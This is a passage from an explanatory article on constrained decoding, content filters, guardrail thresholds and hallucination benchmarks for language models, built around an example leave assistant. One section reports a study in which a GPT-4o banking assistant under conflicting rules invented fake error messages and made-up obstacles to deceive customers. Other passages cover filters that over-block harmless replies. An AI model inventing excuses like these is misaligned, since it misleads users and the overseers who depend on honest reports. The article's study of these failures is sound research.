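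Ray also gave one of the models 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every output was schema-valid whether or not the software enforced the schema, but enforcement cut the share of correct calendar entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 failures with enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo produced an entry for 180 minutes. A calendar program would have accepted that entry, because the schema required a whole number of at least 1 and some meetings do last three hours.

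### Larger models

These models were far smaller than the ones most companies use over the internet. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested larger ones on hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% when it could answer freely and 88.7% when the prompt required detailed JSON. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, mostly because about half its JSON replies reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score back up to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% without reaching the limit.

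The strongest model Fan tested, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems when asked for JSON. This drop of seven problems out of 133 could be due to chance. When the model could reason at length before replying, it scored 94.7% in JSON. Fan only tested asking for a format, without masking under a strict schema. The results may also be less stable than they look, because a later repeat of one Sonnet test gave about 60% instead of 93%, which Fan attributes to changes on the provider's servers.

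Lee and colleagues tested masking. Six models with downloadable weights lost accuracy on average when they had to use a format, but Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast gained a little under enforced JSON. GPT-5.4 nano did well with enforced JSON, but its mathematics score fell 59 points under enforced XML. It sometimes wrote that it would "proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of giving an answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that its developer had trained it for JSON and that this training didn't carry over to XML.

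Developers have since released stronger models. The results so far suggest that a capable model loses little by answering in a simple JSON format, but they don't rule out losses on problems that are hard for it.

Even when a required format doesn't make a model less accurate, the model can still fill it with wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues scored 21 models on whether their output fit a schema and whether its values were correct. Each model received a document, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, produced schema-valid output 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of values right. The best score for values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text taken from scanned pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one record, a model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only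 "country music artist".

The strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the expected answer was "American", and it penalised correct values in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could. The percentages therefore overstate how often the models got facts wrong, but schema checks alone would have missed all the real errors.

### Why some studies find no harm

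Researchers have disagreed about whether strict formats hurt a model's performance since *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) reported that they hurt reasoning but could help with classification. Kurt disputed the results in *Say What You Mean*, a reply on the blog of a company that makes constrained decoding tools. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) called the rebuttal compelling and criticized the original study's prompts and comparisons, but still concluded that structured formats can hurt performance.

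Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking can't lower the chance of a right answer if the prompt, the preceding reasoning and the required format stay the same, and the right answer fits the format. This follows from the formula above, which divides the probability of the right answer's next token by *Z* at each step. *Z* is never more than 1, so the probability rises or stays the same.

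The proof counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong. That makes sense if a program will read the output, but a person might still understand the answer. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model would write "89,000" but the schema forbids the comma. The model might then add an extra zero instead and write "890000". A person would have understood "89,000", so for that reader the mask has turned a right answer into a wrong one. Similarly, accuracy in Ray's arithmetic results fell if answers in any format counted and rose if only valid ones did.

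The proof also makes Ray's calendar result puzzling. Every output was already valid without enforcement, so a mask that blocked only invalid text should have changed almost nothing. The software may have been stricter than the schema, for example by requiring a particular field order or spacing. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which software enforced the schema. The calendar result is therefore better evidence that an implementation can do harm than that masking always does harm.

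Much of the accuracy loss that researchers attribute to masking comes from asking for a format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues compared the same prompts with and without masking. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 showed it without masking. Studies that compare a free-form prompt with a constrained JSON prompt measure both effects together.

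Schemas also differ in how much room they leave for reasoning. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when Fan required it to give only the answer in JSON. With an extra field for reasoning, it scored 58.7%, slightly more than without JSON. Too many fields can also lower scores. Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% with that short schema and 55.3% with a long nested one, though the token limit explains much of the drop.

Geng and colleagues used a schema with a field for reasoning, and constraining the output raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 80.1% to as much as 83.8%. The highest score came from Guidance, a tool whose developers publish the benchmark. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) asked models questions about a passage, using a schema with only an answer field. All six instruction-tuned models lost between 2 and 11 points, while two of the five models without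 that tuning gained. The scoring may have favoured free-form replies, because it counted any reply containing the right phrase as correct.

A schema can also raise accuracy by giving information about the answer. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tasks, models had to join the last letters of four names. Restricting the answer to exactly four letters improved results because it excluded many wrong answers. Across this task and a version with eight names, such restrictions produced gains of up to 17.4%. The leave schema that allows only 20 or 25 would also help by excluding 24.

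Constraints help most when a model often breaks the format. Two of the five small models Chavan tested wrote prices on a receipt as text instead of numbers, and enforcing the schema raised their accuracy on that task from zero to 100%. But when a task required both a web search and an email, one model requested only the search. The schema didn't require both actions, so enforcing it changed nothing. Another model requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email was only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

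Random sampling makes broken formats more common, so it makes constraints look more useful. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested models that fill in text out of order. Without constraints, one of them scored 63.9% on a JSON task when it always took the most likely option, but 22.3% with random sampling, mostly because far more of its outputs broke the format. Adding constraints recovered most of the loss.

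### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

A format does the most damage while the model is still working out its answer, so the usual remedy is to impose it later. The leave assistant would first write freely, "18 months is less than two years, so the employee gets 20 days," and then produce `{"days": 20}` with that sentence in its context. The sentence makes the number 20 much more likely, and the mask has less to change.

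*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) tested a version of this in which the model drafts an answer without constraints, then uses the draft to generate the constrained output. On school mathematics, the share of answers that were both right and valid rose from 15.24% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.36% to 73.92% for one with 1.5 billion. Fan found that when the models reasoned first, Haiku 4.5 regained about 80% of the accuracy it had lost, and GPT-4o-mini regained 87%.

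Lee and colleagues compared two ways of separating reasoning from formatting. Formatting the answer in a second call to the model significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a single reply improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. The second call is therefore less likely to reduce accuracy, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens and takes longer. Nguyen and colleagues instead let the model reason freely until it generates a token that switches the constraints on, which added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests.

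*Let Me Speak Freely?* found that one model sometimes made mistakes when converting its free-form answer into the required format. If the free-form answer always ends in a predictable way, an ordinary program can copy a numerical answer into the format instead. If the reasoning is wrong, the formatted answer will still be wrong.

### Validating afterwards and retrying

Software can also let the model write without a mask, check the finished output against the schema, and ask again if the check fails. The new request can include the error message, such as "days must be a whole number".

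Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, in *Good-Enough Structured Generation*, compared this approach with constrained decoding on the 9,558 real-world schemas that Geng and colleagues had collected. They counted a schema as covered if the model produced a valid output for it, and allowed up to five retries:

| Model | Method | Schemas covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Provider's constrained decoding | 50.2% | 1.7 seconds |
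| GPT-5 nano | Validate and retry | 94% (86% at first attempt) | 3.6 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Provider's constrained decoding | 77.9% | 1.9 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Validate and retry | 98% (91% at first attempt) | 3.1 seconds |

Constrained decoding did badly partly because the usual grammars can't easily express rules such as minimum values or links between fields. A validator checks the finished object, so it can apply all of these rules. The gap was widest on the most complicated schemas, where GPT-5 nano covered 9.5% with constrained decoding and 92.1% with retries.

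When Geng and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Google's constrained decoding, coverage was low because both companies' software rejected many schemas outright. It nearly always produced valid output for the schemas it accepted. An employer with a one-field schema for leave is unlikely to have trouble. The study also gave every schema equal weight, whereas most real use may involve simple ones. Constrained decoding is faster and needs only one attempt, which suits simple formats and impatient users. Retrying suits complicated schemas, but the software can run out of attempts, so it needs a fallback, such as passing the question to a person.

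The two methods also work together. Checking a constrained output afterwards catches violations of rules that the decoding tool didn't enforce, and objects that the length limit cut short.

Both methods accept `{"days": 25}` for the employee with 18 months' service if they check only the schema. The employer can also have the validator check the start date against the leave rule, and a reply that fails that check is wrong rather than badly formatted. If the validator can only partly check whether a reply is true, retrying can hide errors. For example, if the validator rejects 24 as not an allowed value, the model may try 25 next, which the validator will accept.

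## Filtering outputs by content, and why a filter cannot certify truth

A reply in the right format can still contain abuse, somebody's home address or advice the employer has forbidden. Content filters check for such material using a word list, a classifier or a second language model.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers and combines them into one score. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, write the last step as

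score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of numbers for the text, *w* is a list of weights learned in training, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The filter blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold. Training fixes the weights, but whoever deploys the filter can choose the threshold.

A filter can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm by blocking something the policy permits. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses and adds false alarms. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured this trade with Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text. They used it to screen 970 prompts on their way to a small language model. The test sets labelled 720 of the prompts harmful and 250 harmless. Jev scored prompts here rather than replies, but the threshold works the same way:

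| Setting | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Block at 0.50 or above | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Block at 0.765 or above | 4.6% | 4.0% |

"What is suicide?" scored 0.59, so the lower threshold blocks it and the higher one lets it through. A question about choking an opponent in judo scored 0.88, while one about shooting a local politician scored 0.47. Any threshold low enough to block the shooting question also blocks the harmless judo question.

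The better threshold depends on how many questions are harmful and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 questions are harmful. Moving from 0.50 to 0.765 would let the model answer about two more harmful questions and about 670 more harmless ones. The stricter setting, 0.50, is better only if answering a harmful question is at least 300 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. For most services the ratio would be lower, because the harmless prompts in this test resemble harmful ones and ordinary questions seldom do.

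The results also depend on the test prompts. At the 0.50 threshold, the model answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts from one test set and 7.5% of those from the other. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also used 60% of the prompts to pick a threshold that refused at most 10% of the harmless ones. That threshold refused 14% of the harmless prompts in the remaining 40%. An employer should therefore measure both errors on its own questions.

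A better filter can reduce one error without increasing the other. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, an early 2025 test by a security company's research team, compared three cloud platforms at their strictest settings. One stopped 91% of malicious prompts at input and blocked 0.6% of harmless ones. Another stopped 92% of malicious prompts but blocked 13.1% of harmless ones, including 95 mathematics questions. Those products have probably changed since. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models and still found large differences. PolyGuard-8B, one of the more balanced models, missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.11% of safe ones.

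A developer can also set a strict threshold, just low enough to catch every harmful example in a test set, but this doesn't guarantee that the filter will catch others. Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, drew a boundary around the numbers each one computed for 10,000 toxic texts, and calculated the lowest score anywhere inside that boundary. In all three classifiers, some points inside scored below even the strict threshold. This doesn't prove that a real sentence would get through, because the region may include combinations of numbers that no sentence produces.

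### The filter in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions from the public using guidance on the British government's website. *Output guardrails* (July 2024), a design record, explains why the developers added an output filter. Testers had provoked bad answers that the team didn't think it could prevent by improving the model's instructions.

The team considered three designs. Calling a model once for each rule would show clearly which rule an answer broke, but would be slow and expensive. Putting all the rules into one call would be cheaper, but would need a complicated prompt that might fail. Training a model specially for the task would need many examples. With a pilot approaching, the team chose a single call to GPT-4o after the main model wrote its answer. It planned to watch false alarms closely because they would make the service less useful, and was willing to accept missed violations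 while the pilot was closed to the public.

*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, describes a filter that has kept the same basic form. A second model call compares the answer with a numbered list of rules. The call returns "False" if the answer breaks none of them, or "True" with the numbers of the rules it breaks. The example rules cover personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric, so an answer with the wrong tax deadline would break none of them.

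The developers measure accuracy separately. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists factual accuracy and support from the source as criteria alongside "reputational safety". Experts and automated judges score the answers. DSIT, the department responsible for the system, says in its public record, *GOV.UK Chat*, that the service also links each answer to the pages it is based on and reminds users to check them.

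The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that, in two pilots, guardrails stopped all 508 recorded attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate or harmful response. This did not make every answer accurate. The latest accuracy figure was 90%, though many of the remaining answers were incomplete rather than false.

### When a perfect filter can exist

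Amer and colleagues asked when a filter can be perfect, blocking every forbidden output and letting everything else through. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and call it decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly report whether the text is forbidden. They proved that a model that can emit every possible string of characters has a perfect filter if and only if the policy is decidable.

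Half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm can decide the policy, a programmer can use that algorithm as the filter.

For the other half, suppose somebody has a perfect filter and wants to know whether a particular text is forbidden:

1. They run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until it produces that text. The search must end, because the model can emit any string.
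2. They give the text, and the prompt that produced it, to the filter.
3. The filter blocks the text if it is forbidden and passes it if it isn't.

This procedure always finishes with the right answer, so it is an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, then no perfect filter exists either, whether the filter is a word list, a classifier or another language model.

A filter for an undecidable policy must also make infinitely many mistakes. If it made only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and make it perfect, which the theorem rules out. A filter that blocks every forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones, and a filter that passes every permitted output must let through infinitely many forbidden ones.

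### Banned phrases and false arithmetic

Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable. A program can read the text once, compare it with the list of banned phrases and stop at the end, so a perfect filter for those phrases exists.

GOV.UK Chat applies rules of this kind to users' questions. DSIT describes patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards. The system treats a run of 16 digits as a card number and rejects the question. Software can enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule is meant to keep out personal data. A 16-digit order number would trigger it, while "my manager Priya has cancer" matches none of the patterns. The theorem takes the policy as given, so even a perfect filter may enforce the wrong policy.

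A policy might forbid exactly the false sentences of arithmetic, including sentences about all whole numbers that use both addition and multiplication. A program can easily reject "2 + 2 = 5". But "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" covers infinitely many cases, and a program that tries them one by one will never finish if the sentence is true.

A proof may settle a particular sentence of arithmetic, but a perfect filter would need a method that works for all of them. With such a filter, a program could generate every sentence of arithmetic in turn and print the ones that passed. It would eventually print every true sentence and never a false one. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can do this, so the policy is undecidable and no perfect filter for it exists.

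An algorithm can decide whether any arithmetic sentence is true if the sentence uses addition but not multiplication. The leave rule is even simpler because it only requires comparing 18 months with 24. Undecidability therefore doesn't explain why a filter passes "25 days".

### What the theorem does not show

The theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. Suppose an employer will tolerate wrongly blocking 1% of outputs. Amer and colleagues show that some finite list of texts covers more than 99% of what the model produces in practice. A filter that passes only the permitted texts on that list would block every forbidden output and wrongly block less than 1% of outputs. However, someone has to find out which texts on the list are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every possible list.

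Deployed models also have a length limit, so they have finitely many possible outputs. A table holding the right verdict for each one would be a perfect filter, but it would be impractically large. For replies of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would need 10<sup>500</sup> entries. The theorem doesn't rule out a shorter method for a particular system.

The theorem also does not prevent anyone from establishing that a particular claim is true. A proof checker can verify a proof of one arithmetic sentence, even though no program can correctly determine the truth of every such sentence.

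In one respect the practical position is worse than an average suggests, because attackers look for the cases a filter gets wrong. The expected loss per use is at least

share of uses by attackers × chance that an attack succeeds × loss from a success.

Suppose one use in 1,000 is an attack, a tenth of attacks succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The average loss is then $5 per use, however well the filter performs for everybody else. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and attacker, instead of demanding that a system "never" produce something.

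They also point out that controlling actions can be easier than judging text. Software that can see and stop every action a program is about to take can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions. An employer can stop the leave assistant from editing payroll records without judging anything it writes.

### The same reply can be true or false

Filters mostly fail on everyday factual claims for a simpler reason, which is that the evidence isn't in the text. The assistant tells an employee with 18 months' service, "You get 25 days," and gives the same reply to a colleague with nine years' service. The reply is false for the first employee and true for the second, but a filter that sees only the reply must give it the same score both times.

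Moving the filter's threshold can't separate the true replies from the false ones. Suppose 30% of the people who receive this reply have less than two years' service. Passing the reply gives those people a false answer, while blocking it withholds a true answer from the other 70%. A classifier trained on past mistakes might learn that "25 days" is often wrong, but it still couldn't determine which of the two employees was asking. A true reply can also become false, with its wording unchanged, if the employer amends the rule.

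Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested Jev on replies, giving it only the reply and not the user's question. In the leave example, the question would help only if the employee had mentioned their length of service. To judge the reply, the software needs the employee's start date and the rule in force.

Tests of content filters often leave out factual accuracy. Unit 42 was studying harmful content and attacks, so it switched off the platforms' checks for factual support. Its results therefore don't measure how often those platforms let a false answer through.

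### What over-blocking costs

Suppose the employer's handbook counts days off for medical treatment as sick leave. An employee asks whether chemotherapy appointments come out of their annual leave. The assistant drafts a correct reply, "No, days off for cancer treatment are sick leave," but the filter blocks it because it names an illness. The employee books ten days of annual leave for the appointments. The employee never finds out that the assistant had the right answer, so nobody records the loss.

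Filters sometimes withhold useful replies. In an example from *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026), a user claimed that Hindus were less successful because they were unintelligent. The model replied that this was inaccurate and rooted in a stereotype. Human reviewers had rated the reply safe, but the filter flagged it and the system replaced it with a shorter refusal. The refusal still pointed out the discriminatory premise, but the user lost the detailed correction.

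When Cognetti and Krishnamachari used Jev to check some of the replies as well as the prompts, it blocked 13 replies. One of the researchers read all 13 and judged six to be safe. The proportion is uncertain with so few cases, but the result shows why an employer should read a sample of what its filter blocks as well as what it passes.

Filters can also remove information before a model learns it. Developers use them to clean training text, and *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared several of these filters with human judgments. Only one filter flagged a sentence that gave practical information about a health condition. An annotator wanted to keep the sentence because people with the condition would otherwise lose that information.

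Amer and colleagues connect losses like these to their theorem. If any permitted output might be the one somebody needs, a filter must pass every permitted output to guarantee that its blocking does no harm. A filter that also blocked every forbidden output would be perfect, and no perfect filter exists for an undecidable policy. A weaker guarantee may be achievable, because several replies can often meet the same need. For example, when the filter blocks the reply about chemotherapy, the software could show a link to the handbook's page on sick leave instead.

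The same paper notes that a restriction can hide evidence of its own faults. If a filter blocks the replies that would reveal a bad rule, the absence of complaints doesn't show that the rule is good. Employees therefore need a way to challenge a refusal without going through the assistant.

### Invented excuses under conflicting rules

The filter discussed so far acts on text the model has already written. Restrictions can also affect what a model writes, and some evidence suggests that conflicting restrictions can lead it to invent things.

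*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a test of a banking assistant built on GPT-4o. Its rules were to withhold billing data until the customer entered a one-time password, to stay in character, to keep its rules secret and always to try to help. A user without a password threatened that the connection would "die". The assistant replied with what looked like a software error message, and did so twice more, though no such error had occurred. When the user offered to enter a password, it began responding normally again.

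The three researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, then ran controlled experiments. They made it impossible for the assistant to fulfil the customer's request and had a second model play an increasingly frustrated customer. They added instructions in stages, gradually removing the honest ways to respond, and counted the turns in which the assistant invented an outside obstacle:

| Main change at each stage | Turns | Turns with an invented obstacle |
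|---|---|---|
| Threats and hints, with honest responses still available | 360 | 0 |
| Warnings against sharing data | 60 | 0 |
| Data removed, and leaving character penalised | 300 | 22 |
| No appeal to company policy | 30 | 4 |
| No retractions, and sample excuses supplied | 300 | 100 |

In one session the prompt described only a screen that was still loading. The assistant blamed an "audit restriction" and then a slow hand-off between two computer systems, neither of which appeared in the prompt. A version set up as a personnel helpdesk blamed a backlog in the payroll database. The number of inventions varied widely across eight long sessions, with none in two of them and 30 in another.

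The inventions counted here were less spontaneous than Rodríguez and colleagues suggest. The early stages allowed the assistant to offer "plausible explanations" and hinted at this kind of excuse, and the later stages built on them. The stage in the last row also supplied sample excuses and fragments of error messages for the model to complete. But permission and hints alone produced no inventions in 360 turns, so the loss of honest alternatives seems to have mattered. It is also unclear at which stage the inventions began, because the paper describes the assistant citing made-up audit restrictions at the second stage, where the results table has a count of zero.

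The researchers also tried supplying the customer's real balance partway through. The assistant used it if it had not yet invented anything, and partially recovered in one trial after a single invention. It ignored the balance in the four trials where it had already invented information in at least two turns and the data arrived at turn 10 or later. The researchers ran each condition only once, and all the controlled experiments used GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since been released and may behave differently.

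The paper's broader claims about guardrails are plausible but untested. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that ordinary business rules, combined with routine system failures, create the same conflicts in deployed products. They expect content filters to miss the resulting excuses, which are polite and on topic. They also suspect that systems which reject a reply and ask the model to try again will encourage excuses tailored to the reason for the rejection. The paper doesn't show that a filter causes a model to make things up when it only replaces a finished reply with a fixed message, which leaves the model with nothing to explain.

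One result suggests a remedy. At the stage where the data disappeared, assistants in four of the five banking departments invented obstacles. The compliance assistant was the exception. Its formal manner let it reply that a matter was under review or that it was not authorised to comment. An employer can similarly allow the leave assistant to reply, "I can't open your record at the moment. Please ask HR."

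## Measuring how often a model is wrong

Once the leave assistant is allowed to reply "Please ask HR", it can give a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer. An employer choosing a model wants to know how often it will answer wrongly. Developers and researchers publish "hallucination rates", but one family of models can have very different rates on different tests. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without web search, had rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. The same family had rates of 65% to 85% on the paper's own test, which covers more obscure topics and requires citations.

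The questions explain part of that gap. Rates also depend on whether the model can look things up, and on what the tester counts.

### What the rate is a share of

Suppose an employer puts 100 questions to the leave assistant. It declines ten and answers 90, with three claims in each reply. Nine of the replies contain one false claim, and everything else is right. The employer could then calculate four different error rates:

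| Share of what? | Wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | 9 of 270 | 3.3% |
| All questions | 9 of 100 | 9% |
| All replies that attempt an answer | 9 of 90 | 10% |
| All questions that did not get a right answer | 9 of 19 | 47% |

A supplier could publish any of these as its hallucination rate. A prominent test uses the last one, although it looks like an odd choice.

### Accuracy, net score and hallucination rate

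AA-Omniscience tests what models know without looking it up, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs it and publishes three measures, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines roughly as follows:

- accuracy = right answers ÷ all questions
- net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions
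- hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined)

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrongly, so the model got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 ÷ (12 + 9), or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the exact rate could be from 51% to 63%.

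Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Because the rate covers only the questions it failed to get right, it is wrong on at most 4% of all questions. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, because higher accuracy would have put its net score among the top three, which all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. It therefore leaves at least a third of the questions without a fully right answer.

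Guessing can raise both a model's accuracy and its hallucination rate, which could explain why the most accurate model also has a high hallucination rate. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 can reliably answer 67, has an even chance of being right on another 24, and declines the last nine. If it attempts the 24, it gets 12 right and 12 wrong, which exactly matches the published accuracy and net score. If it declined them instead, its accuracy would fall to 67% and its hallucination rate to zero, but its net score would still be 67. The split is hypothetical, but it shows that two models with the same net score can differ a lot in how often they give wrong answers.

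The net score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, which won't suit every user. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% right, and so about 1.6% wrong. With equal weights, it scores 58 and Fable 5.2 scores 67. If a wrong answer does five times as much harm as a right answer does good, Gemini scores 52 (60 − 5 × 1.6) and Fable scores 19 (79 − 5 × 12). Gemini scores higher once a wrong answer counts for more than about 1.8 times as much as a right one. An employer whose staff can easily ask HR instead would probably want the more cautious model.

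A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8%.

The test has also become harder. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test launched in November 2025 with 6,000 questions, only three models were more likely to give a right answer than a wrong one. The best net score was only slightly above zero. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't comparable, and the rise from about zero to 67 understates how much the best models have improved.

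### Claims with citations, and whether web search helps

An employee may ask the leave assistant a follow-up question and expect to see the answer's source. HalluHard tests models in this kind of conversation. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, so the tested model gives three replies. The instructions require the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

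To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 per subject. Their judging software searches the web for the cited source, opens the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of test questions, but said the questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

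For programming, the software instead scores each reply as a whole, counting it as a hallucination if it uses any package, function or installation command that doesn't exist. A long program with one invented function therefore counts the same as a long program with ten. The overall average combines three rates measured per claim with one measured per reply.

The models date from late 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The researchers ran two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, both with and without web search:

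| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

A model without web search has to cite from memory, and a true claim with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination here, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false.

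People disagree about how far web search solves the problem. On SimpleQA, a test with short answers, GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1% right, which left little room for improvement because about 3% of the test's own answers may be wrong. Fan and colleagues argue that search does not resolve hallucination, because even their best configuration failed on about 30% of claims. Search still helped a great deal in their tests, halving the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5. Rates rose slightly with search in two of the eight comparisons, Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on legal questions, but both rises are small enough to be chance.

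Search did more to stop models inventing sources than to stop them misreporting real ones. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share whose source didn't support them fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, the share of unsupported claims fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Unsupported claims remained common partly because the models often couldn't open PDFs, the format of most research papers, so they cited papers they had not read in full. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias, whose pages are easier to open, so its better score may partly reflect its choice of sources.

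The judging software makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten replies. The software agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references, but on only 87.9% of judgments about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of those judgments. A difference of a few points between two models on this test is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

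Depending on the model, 3–20% of the faulty references in a first reply also turned up again in later replies, and outside programming the rates tended to rise as conversations went on. Testing each question in a fresh conversation would miss this.

### Right once and right every time

Most tests report the share of attempts that succeed. A payroll department also needs to know whether an AI assistant will answer correctly every time an employee asks a version of the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with tasks that most people find easy. One task asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

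Researchers at Google wrote 544 prompts in 136 families. The four prompts in a family test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each of 18 models attempted every prompt six times without tools.

For each family they then estimated two probabilities, both based on running each of the four prompts four times, or 16 runs in all. One is the chance that at least one run succeeds, and the other is the chance that all 16 do. If a model got a prompt right *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all right is

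C(*c*, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four items from *c*. This is 1 for a prompt the model always got right and 5 ÷ 15, or one third, for a prompt it got right five times. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the family's score. Suppose a model gets three prompts right every time and the fourth five times out of six. It has succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts, or 96%, but its chance of getting all 16 runs right is only a third.

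| Model | Single attempt | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100.0% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, but 29 points behind when every run has to succeed.

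Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely fail for lack of ability. The score for at least one success makes this look more certain than it is, because a model gets full credit for a family of four prompts even if it never solves three of them. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in the strict score came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were of this kind. Its chance of solving an individual prompt was 97.8% with one attempt and 97.9% with four, so asking it the same question again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

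These percentages don't apply to ordinary office questions. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, although 16 of the 18 models in the results came out later. More than half of the prompts include an image, and mistakes in reading images account for 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the top nine models got all 16 runs right 83–97% of the time. People working without tools got about 91% of the original prompts right, even after the researchers had dropped those that more than one person in four failed.

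The results also depend on settings and scoring. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when it reasoned less before each answer. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless prompts, and Kelly and colleagues counted each refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as successes would have raised its score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

### The same questions every day

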